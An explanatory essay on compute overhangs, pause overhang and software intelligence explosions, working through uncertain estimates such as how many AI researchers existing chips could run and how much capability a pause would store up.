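# How uncertain inputs affect estimates of compute overhang and sudden jumps in AI capability

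## What compute overhangs and sudden capability jumps are

A compute overhang is computing power that AI developers could quickly use to build or run more capable AI, but have not yet. Forecasters care about overhangs because they could allow AI to improve suddenly. If someone develops the software needed to exploit existing hardware, or a government lifts a restriction on its use, labs could start using that hardware within months. A jump could also happen without spare hardware if AI systems that do AI research improved their own software, and the improved systems then did the research even faster. Forecasts of both kinds of jump depend on a few numbers that nobody has measured well. Because these numbers are multiplied together, modest disagreements about each can lead to disagreement about whether a jump will happen at all.

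### Compute and effective compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power, which includes specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a lab's use of compute into work for customers, safety, and capability research, which means training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods. For overhangs, the broader distinction between training and inference matters more. A developer uses *training compute* once, to produce a model, and *inference compute* whenever the finished model runs. Inference compute therefore grows with the number of copies and the hours they run. The compute that goes into training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

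Better software gets more out of the same chips. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) accounts for this with *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a lab's largest training run takes 10^25 arithmetic operations. A few years later, chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar, the lab spends five times as much, and its software needs a tenth of the compute to reach a given performance. Physical compute has grown 2 × 5 = 10 times, to 10^26 operations. Effective compute has grown 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 times, so the old software would have needed 10^27 operations to match the new run. Forecasters count this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because they can then add the contributions instead of multiplying them. In this example, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 + 1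 = 2 OOMs.

The same arithmetic applies to running models. If software cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten, the same chips can run ten times as many copies. But the compute needed for training and for running may fall at different rates, and "effective compute" can refer to either. Davidson uses the term for training, while Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for running. Tadepalli measures it in researcher-equivalents, the amount of human research labour that AI on those chips could replace.

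### Hardware overhang and where the idea came from

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives the usual definition. There is a hardware overhang if enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. Owners could then repurpose that hardware, and many more powerful systems would probably follow soon after the first. If the software instead arrives before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while.

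The idea goes back at least to *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a conference talk in Munich. The talk took up an argument then popular with AI forecasters that processing power beyond the human brain's would become cheap within decades, the software would follow within about two more decades, and human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. The second step, about software, is the weak one. Sandberg (2010) points out in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk, that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence, so software may have been the real bottleneck.

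If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of what its makers can afford. Nobody will be able to run many more copies until more hardware arrives, so progress will at first be limited to the pace of hardware. If software is the constraint, chips will keep getting cheaper for years while researchers are stuck, and when the breakthrough comes, the hardware available will be far better than the AI needs. People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive late and suddenly. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

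Others soon adopted the idea. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in their essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought hardware overhang to a much wider readership, as one reason the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be fast.

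In the 2010 argument, the software is an insight that is either there or missing. So far, capability has instead improved gradually, and labs have trained many of their best models near the limit of what they could afford, which looks more like Sandberg's gentle case. But that case is now less gentle than it was, because training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a lab that has just trained one can run many copies on the same chips.

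### Three sources of a jump

The first source is hardware that labs can divert, whether it is idle or serving customers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a developer with a working artificial researcher could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by giving them priority over other workloads, or within weeks if it had to install new machines. Waiting for effective compute to grow would take longer. At a growth rate of about tenfold a year, an 18-fold increase at constant cost takes a little over a year.

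The second is *pause overhang*, the capability that developers could gain quickly after a halt because hardware or algorithms kept improving during it. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* observes that a technology can stand still while its inputs keep improving. For AI, the main such input is hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring pause overhang in OOMs of training compute. Suppose a government caps training runs for two years, while the largest run that a lab could otherwise afford doubles every six months. That makes four doublings, a factor of 16, or 1.2 OOMs.

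The lab may not be able to use all of that compute on the day the cap ends. The possibilities range from catching up at once to where it would have been, to resuming at the old rate, in which case a two-year pause delays it by two years. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, partly because labs learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A jump also happens only if the cap ends suddenly or labs find a way around it.

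The third source is AI that improves its own software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems, which expand it again. This loop can run quickly because a lab can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas labs usually wait years for factories to produce better hardware. If progress keeps accelerating this way with hardware held fixed, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*. The first part of the loop is already visible. In March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, and by August it did 26%. This increase doesn't show how the loop will end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term "recursive self-improvement"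 equally to loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

The three can also add up. A pause on training leaves more chips for the artificial researchers to run on when it ends.

### How sudden is sudden?

In this literature, a jump in AI capability can be a steep but continuous rise. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Forecasters disagree about how steep the rise will be, and they measure steepness in at least four ways.

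Davidson counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The measure therefore depends on AI's capabilities rather than its actual use. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson guesses that this change in capability will take about three years and that deployment across nearly the whole economy will take about ten if developers manage to align the AI.

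The result also depends on the starting point. Davidson calls the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Davidson's best guess for that period is under a year. A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows the effect within a single curve, using a capability index that runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Under the model's assumptions, the first half of that range takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

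A second measure is how many years of progress at the old pace fit into one year. A third is how long the pace takes to become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues use both. They define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of advances into months or less, and they calculate when a tenfold pace would arrive. The fourth measure is a yes-or-no test of whether the acceleration sustains itself. Tadepalli considers it self-sustaining if each improvement in the technology keeps raising its rate of growth while human labour and compute stay fixed.

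These measures can give very different results. The first two rows below show invented paths in which software efficiency doubled every year before AI took over the research. The third uses Chan and colleagues' central case, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

| Path after AI takes over the research | Years of old-pace progress in the first year | When the pace is ten times the old one | Self-sustaining? |
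|---|---|---|---|
| Pace jumps tenfold, then each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | About 5.6 | At the start only | No |
| No initial jump, but each doubling takes 5% less time than the last | 1 | After about 18 years | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues' central case | About 1.4 | After about 17 months | Yes |

The first path would feel like an explosion to anyone living through it. It fits more than five years of progress into one, but the pace falls back below its old level after a little over four years. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion, which would rule this path out even though it compresses years of progress into months. The second path does have self-sustaining acceleration, but it would be hardly noticeable for years and may never reach a tenfold pace. Software efficiency would first have to double 45 times, which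 is more than 13 orders of magnitude, and it could reach its effective limits (the point past which nobody can make software more efficient) long before that.

Davidson's measure can differ from the other three. In a simple version of the model, where AI does none of the research, human investment raises the effective compute of the largest training run by about 0.5 OOMs a year. If full automation needs only one OOM more than 20% automation, the transition between them takes two years. In the full model, transitions that take less than a year happen mostly because this compute gap is small and a larger share of the world's chips can be moved onto one training run. In some cases, AI that has already automated much of the research also speeds up the transition.

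### Best guesses, ranges and thresholds

The size of that gap is an uncertain input. Davidson's *point estimate*, the single best guess, is 4 OOMs, which would take eight years to cross at 0.5 OOMs a year. The plausible *range* is about 1 to 8 OOMs, or two to 16 years at the same speed. A *probability distribution* also gives each value a weight, so it shows whether two years is as likely as eight. To get a distribution for the final answer, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which reruns the model many times on random draws of its inputs. Half of the results were below 2.9 years, a tenth below 0.8 and a tenth above 12.5.

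The median of such a distribution can differ from the result of setting every input to its best guess. In Davidson's full model, the best guesses put the crossing at about five years, while the simulation's median is three. One reason is that some inputs constrain each other. If human-level AI is easy to train, the gap on the way to it can't be large, which lowers the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

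A duration at least responds smoothly to its inputs. Raise the gap from 4 OOMs to 4.3 and eight years become 8.6. A yes-or-no result behaves differently near its threshold. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on the returns to research effort, roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once, and the threshold is 1. Tadepalli requires two such returns to exceed 1, one for how efficiently AI does research tasks and one for how many of those tasks it can do. The point estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, so on best guesses the answer is yes. But the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and when Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random, both conditions held in only 49% of draws. (Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges that went in.)

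The median of the lower return across those draws is 0.99, which changes the answer from yes to no. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 given the data, and the difference would also be hard to observe in the world over a few years. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, a return of 1.07 shortens each doubling by about 5%, which is the slow second path in the table, while 0.99 lengthens each by less than 1%. The width of the interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, is a larger problem. At 0.45, progress fades quickly once AI has taken over the research, while at 2.52 it keeps accelerating, and the evidence so far is consistent with both.

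## How many AI systems existing hardware could run

A developer with a working artificial researcher could run many copies of it on the first day, before improving the software. The number depends on the chips the developer already has. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could support about 20 million artificial researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

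Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. If a developer's chips can generate T tokens a day, and an AI system needs D tokens to do a human researcher's daily work, the chips can run T/D such systems. Chan and colleagues use T = 10^13 and D = 5 × 10^5, which gives an estimate of 2 × 10^7 systems.

### Tokens per day

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which Denain, Ho and Sevilla wrote in 2025 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They estimated T in two ways.

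One estimate starts from OpenAI's hardware, which was then equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s to run models. Chips running models reach perhaps 5% to 30% of their top speed, so these could do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter, or internal number, that the model uses. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, or 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could therefore generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

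The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion.

The number of chips is the least uncertain input. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, then multiplies by several uncertain factors, which depend on questions such as whether that figure includes cooling and which chips the power feeds. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's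 computing went to running models for users. That would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the earlier figure, so 10^13 tokens a day now looks low.

But the number of tokens a chip can generate per second depends on the length of the text that the model is working from. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that, depending on this length, the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with the same model. Longer text slows the chips down because they have to fetch stored results for all the text so far each time they generate a token. ChatGPT's messages are mostly short, whereas an AI system doing research would work from a long record of code and experimental results. T could therefore fall several-fold if a developer moved its chips from chat to research.

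### Tokens per researcher-day

Chan and colleagues take D from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from 2024. In runs of up to eight hours, models generated half a million tokens on average. That figure measures how many tokens the models used, whether or not they did as well as a person would have in a day.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla again made the estimate in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by that gives 80 million workers. The second uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 7 million workers and a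 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers tasks that AI could already do in 2025, while Chan and colleagues count future systems that could do all of a researcher's job.

An older method ignores tokens and divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. At 10^15 operations a second per brain, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the median. On these figures, a brain uses hundreds of times as many operations for a token's worth of thought as GPT-5 uses for a token. Either a GPT-5 token does much less than a token's worth of human thought, or the brain is a poor guide to how much computing power AI needs.

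### How the errors combine

Chan and colleagues get their range by varying D tenfold in each direction and holding T fixed. When both vary, their errors are easier to combine in orders of magnitude, because division becomes subtraction: log N = log T − log D, where N is the number of researchers. If T is too high and D too low, or the reverse, the sizes of the errors add. If the errors are independent, they usually cancel in part. If they are also bell-shaped on the log scale, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

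Suppose T is uncertain by half an order of magnitude in each direction, about as much as in the hardware route above, and D by a full order of magnitude. In the worst case, the errors add up to 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 32. If the inputs are independent, the combined error is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 orders of magnitude, a factor of 13. In the table, each input's range is a 90% interval around the value that Chan and colleagues use.

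| Error in T, each way | Error in D, each way | Range if the errors add | Range if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 2 million to 200 million | 2 million to 200 million |
| 1.4× | 10× | 1.4 million to 280 million | 2 million to 205 million |
| 3.2× | 10× | 630,000 to 630 million | 1.5 million to 260 million |
| 10× | 10× | 200,000 to 2 billion | 770,000 to 520 million |

Most of the width of the range comes from the larger error, which is in how many tokens a day's research takes, so better data on that would narrow the range a lot. The remaining error in the count of OpenAI's chips is about 1.4×, and removing it would make little difference.

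T and D may be correlated. A larger model produces fewer tokens on the same chips but may use fewer for each task, in which case T and D would fall together and their ratio would change less. With a correlation of 0.5, the third row's independent range narrows to between 2.7 million and 147 million. Long research tasks could instead lower T and raise D. A correlation of −0.5 widens the range to between 950,000 and 420 million.

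### If expert systems cost more to run

None of these ranges allows for a change in the computing power needed to run each system. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level systems will need about as much as today's. If each one needs ten times as much, the count falls by a factor of ten.

| Running cost compared with today's | Artificial researchers | Range (D uncertain by 10× each way) | Multiple of 10,000 people |
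|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 million | 2 million to 200 million | 2,000 |
| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 to 20 million | 200 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 2,000 to 200,000 | 2 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's rough total for all frontier lab employees. At a thousand times today's cost, there is almost no overhang, and the situation is closer to the alternative that AI Impacts describes, in which the first powerful systems are expensive and rare. This situation might not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, which would eliminate a thousandfold excess in three years.

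The likelihood of a large excess depends partly on what AI agents cost to run. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), found moderate evidence that agents cost more per hour of human work replaced as their tasks get longer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. These figures are probably too high, because Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach a given task length by that length, but the budget also has to cover successes on much longer tasks. Costs calculated for each run in METR's data stay near 3% of the human cost and don't rise from one model to the next.

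OpenAI's own use of AI gives another check on the headcount. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000, so the average must be at least $940. The research organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for each human workday, so an agent's eight-hour day costs at least $300. Half a million output tokens would have cost $5 at GPT-5's price. Part of this sixtyfold gap comes from profit margins, more expensive models and the cost of reading input, so it overstates the difference in hardware. Even so, it seems quite possible that existing hardware could run only a tenth as many of the systems labs already use as that token count implies.

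### Taking the chips from customers

Customers already appeared to be using most of the capacity for 10^13 tokens a day, since Epoch AI's estimate from actual use was about as high as its estimate from hardware. OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT to run all 20 million AI researchers. With a tenth of the capacity, it could run 2 million.

A lab could technically be quick to switch chips from serving customers to running artificial researchers. When security rules restricted work on OpenAI's strongest model in August 2026, other research projects took up about 85% of the freed computing power within a week. But OpenAI was moving chips between its own experiments, so it had no paying customers to turn away. A lab may also be unable to divert some chips, because cloud companies use them to sell the lab's models under their own contracts. And diverting chips is becoming more expensive as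 demand outgrows supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them about 3.4-fold. A lab that expected an intelligence explosion might divert the chips anyway. It could also use the other half of its chips, which it uses for research, though artificial researchers would need many of those for their experiments.

### Whether tokens measure work

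Dividing by D makes sense only if a given number of tokens yields a roughly fixed amount of work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight models 500 real software problems, four times each. Token use on the same problem differed by up to 30 times between runs. When a model's four runs on a problem were ranked by token use, its success rate rose slightly from the lowest run to the second lowest and then levelled off. In the runs that used the most tokens, the models kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Human ratings of how long a problem would take only weakly predicted the tokens it used, which casts doubt on converting human working days into tokens.

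The price of similar work also depends on the model. On the long AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.79 at about $90 a task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.77 at $16.50. Higher performance can also take many more tokens. On the office-style computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed about 14% with 37,000 output tokens per task, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.5% with 225,000. If expert research needs that extra performance, D is higher than an average over ordinary runs.

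Company usage figures show how imprecise it is to convert tokens into numbers of researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's staff generate roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. If a researcher's daily work equals half a million tokens, every Meta employee would already have the equivalent of two full-time researchers working for them.

### From headcount to capability

If existing hardware could run 20 million AI systems, each as good as one of the 10,000 human researchers they would join, research would have 2,000 times the labour. Progress would probably speed up by less than that. Economists often model the pace of research as proportional to labour raised to a power, λ. With 2,000 times the labour, progress would be about 45 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and about 10 times as fast if λ is 0.3. A low λ also reduces the effect of errors in the headcount. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold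 error in the headcount leads to about a threefold error in the estimated pace.

Chan and colleagues' central value for λ is 1.40, based on past growth in AI research. With that value, a sudden 2,000-fold increase in research labour would make progress more than 40,000 times as fast. They warn that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour, as they surely do here.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why only a limited number of researchers can be useful at any given time. A second factory can double the number of robots made, but a second research team doesn't add a discovery if it only repeats the first team's. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others, as when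 an experiment depends on the result of an earlier one. No number of extra engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

Copies of one AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

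A developer may therefore not want to run as many copies as possible. It could use the same chips to run fewer copies of a smarter model, or let each copy think for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compared Claude Opus 5.0 at its highest standard setting with a version that did even more reasoning. The extra reasoning raised the total cost by 53% and made the research about 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A lab that used the extra reasoning for every copy would run about a third fewer copies and might still make faster progress.

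## How much capability a pause would store up

Some opponents of pausing AI development expect pause overhang to cause a jump in capability when work resumes, which would give people less time to adapt and fix problems than steady progress would.

The argument that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capability depends on four assumptions: chips keep improving during the pause, companies keep building and installing them, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and developers can use all of this quickly once the pause ends. If one of these is wrong, the jump would be smaller but may still happen.

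The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* bases its argument mostly on chips improving during a pause. Proposals for a pause usually leave out hardware research, which is politically harder to stop because chips have many other uses. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, AI systems would be 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. Progress has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and ten years at that rate would give a more than 50-fold gain. The essay also predicts that the pause would end in a rushed or haphazard way rather than gradually.

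### A formula for the stored gain

In orders of magnitude, the gain that a pause stores up is

G = T × (h + s × a)

where T is the length of the pause in years, h is the annual growth in the hardware a lab could use, a is the normal annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, and s is the share of that growth that continues during the pause.

A low value for h is 0.17 OOMs a year, equivalent to Epoch AI's 49%. This assumes that a lab spends as much on its first big training run after the pause as on its last one before. A high value is 0.70, the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That growth includes rising budgets and longer training runs. For a, *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, or 0.48 to 1.78 OOMs.

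The share s depends on what the government bans. It could be close to zero if the government stops all AI research, but much of the research could continue if it only caps computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to the main phase of training in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or with eight H100 chips. But this counts improvements rather than the efficiency each one added, so if those that needed more compute also added the most efficiency, less than half of the progress would continue.

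The table applies the formula to a two-year pause. The progress forgone is what the labs would have gained in those two years without a pause, with training compute growing by 0.70 OOMs a year and algorithms improving at their full rate.

| Hardware growth (OOMs a year) | Algorithmic growth that continues (OOMs a year) | Stored gain | Progress forgone | Catch-up beats the old pace if it takes less than |
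|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0 (none of 3× a year) | 0.3 OOMs (2.2×) | 2.4 OOMs | 3.5 months |
| 0.17 | 0.24 (half of 3× a year) | 0.8 OOMs (6.7×) | 2.4 OOMs | 8 months |
| 0.70 | 0.24 (half of 3× a year) | 1.9 OOMs (75×) | 2.4 OOMs | 19 months |
| 0.17 | 1.78 (all of 60× a year) | 3.9 OOMs (8,000×) | 5.0 OOMs | 19 months |
| 0.70 | 1.78 (all of 60× a year) | 5.0 OOMs (90,000×) | 5.0 OOMs | 24 months |

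The rate of algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the stored gain. Raising it from 0.24 to 1.78 adds about 3 OOMs, while moving from the low to the high value for hardware adds about 1. But a pause also forgoes more progress when algorithms improve faster. The last column therefore shows how long the pre-pause pace would have taken to produce the stored gain, which is only 8 to 24 months as long as some research continues. Labs could need anything from weeks to several years to catch up, and that time usually determines whether the catch-up is faster than the progress forgone.

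Much larger estimates often depend on one generous input. In the comments on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post that disputes the case against pausing, a reader calculated that a three-year pause would make the next big training run 32,000 times larger. The reader multiplied a 64-fold gain from hardware by 64 for algorithms and 8 for higher spending. The hardware gain requires computing per dollar to quadruple every year. At the measured rate of 49% a year, it would grow only 3.3-fold in three years, and the total would fall to about 1,700. That would still be a very large jump, but most of it would come from algorithms.

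### Algorithms when compute stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie algorithmic progress more closely to computing power. They measure capability by METR's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that AI agents complete half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute that OpenAI used for research and training also grew exponentially. Their model has two equations:

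growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The second equation describes the steady rate that research eventually reaches. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the horizon's growth rate.

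The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models provide a test of the first equation. Each family comes in several sizes that share the same algorithms, so the differences between sizes mostly reflect compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, with some levelling off at the top of the range. This fits the equation, but the evidence comes from only two families.

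Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would first reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

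A pause might stop compute growth. Researchers could still run the same number of experiments, so algorithms would keep improving for a while, but each new idea would be harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, and doubling the number of experiments would double the pace of research (λ = 1). Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute were then frozen for two years, efficiency would rise 3.1-fold instead of ninefold, which is about half the normal progress in orders of magnitude. About half of the ideas also survived in Barnett's count.

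Together with the low value for hardware growth, this gives a stored gain of nearly sevenfold, enough to make the time horizon about 2.4 times as long. Growth of that size took about nine months at the 2019–2025 pace. The model assumes that experiments, not labour, limit progress, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion and could underestimate the stored gain if AI systems kept doing research during the pause.

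### How quickly labs could use the stock

If the chips are already running in data centres, labs could switch them to training within weeks, and the first large training run would take a few months more. This would be faster than the old pace in most rows of the table. But if labs had to build the data centres first, the whole process could take years.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long it takes to get more computing power at different scales. Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A new data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Some companies build much faster,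 such as xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI thinks the true effect of scale might be only half as large.

The stock of hardware would also keep growing early in a pause, because data centres already under construction would still open unless their owners cancelled them. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of those due to open during a two-year pause would already be under construction when it began.

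Labs would also have missed two years of practice and income. AI Impacts notes that better models bring in revenue and attract researchers, which both help build the next model. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that many steps must happen in sequence, and that labs probably could not use up a large overhang within months. A longer pause could, however, make catching up quicker. In the two-sided race that *Agreements Have a Clock* models, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause that both sides respect, but less than six after two years of it.

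### Pauses in other technologies

Nobody has paused AI, so history might be a better guide. For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched 21 case studies and a database of 135 technologies, several hundred graphs in all, for a steady trend that stopped and then caught up rapidly. An example counted only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and better inputs caused the catch-up. Heninger also checked technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. The study found no examples of overhang.

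The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime. Two years of very rapid gains followed, but they didn't quite reach the old trend, and then progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, and with more investment someone might have built a jet car sooner.

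Other cases looked similar on a graph but had different causes. Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up because the next design needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators slowed whenever a design reached its limits. American Prohibition was a real ban, but Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol. People also drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. Advocates of nuclear power hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, as they were in the 1960s, but nobody expects them to become a million times cheaper, as the old trend would suggest.

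Readers of the study proposed another example, the naval treaties that limited battleships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving while the treaties held, and the United States then built many aircraft carriers. One reader estimated that its carrier strength rose eightfold during the war. Heninger found tonnage figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but for no other great power. The figures turned out to be unreliable, and some were apparently off by a factor of ten. The United States would also have built far more ships once it was at war, even without the treaties.

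Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one, partly because governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. Investors and researchers may also have moved on to other fields by the time an AI pause ended. But few of the technologies in the study were paused from outside while a crucial input kept improving, so the study is only weak evidence about such a pause.

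A pause in AI development might store up capability in this way. A reader commented on AI Impacts' blog that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, whereas the limit for AI may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not labs pause. The jet car fits this argument, since airlines and air forces would have paid for better jet engines even if nobody had raced cars. But AI makes up a much larger share of the market for its chips than car racing did of the market for jet engines.

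### Whether companies would keep buying chips

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that AI progress needs. Chip makers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. The post cites the 2023 chip shortage as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom. Commenters objected that the shortage could just reflect how long factories take to build. They also expected a realistic pause to cover only the largest training runs, so people would keep buying chips to run existing models and play video games.

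*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) works through a pessimistic scenario for an investor. An international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from 2028, and progress later resumes at half its unrestricted rate. Spending on training falls by 90%. Computing gets cheaper, so people run existing models more, which offsets some of the lost demand. Even so, chip companies immediately lose 56% of their market value. These figures depend heavily on the paper's assumptions, but they illustrate how a pause could make new factories hard to finance.

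Other buyers already use much of the world's AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If they use about half their share to serve customers, as OpenAI does, training and research take up less than a quarter of the world's supply. Chip orders could fall by more than that, because companies buy chips for the demand they expect in a few years. The labs' share may also grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading labs that start with 20% of the supply reach about 80% within five years.

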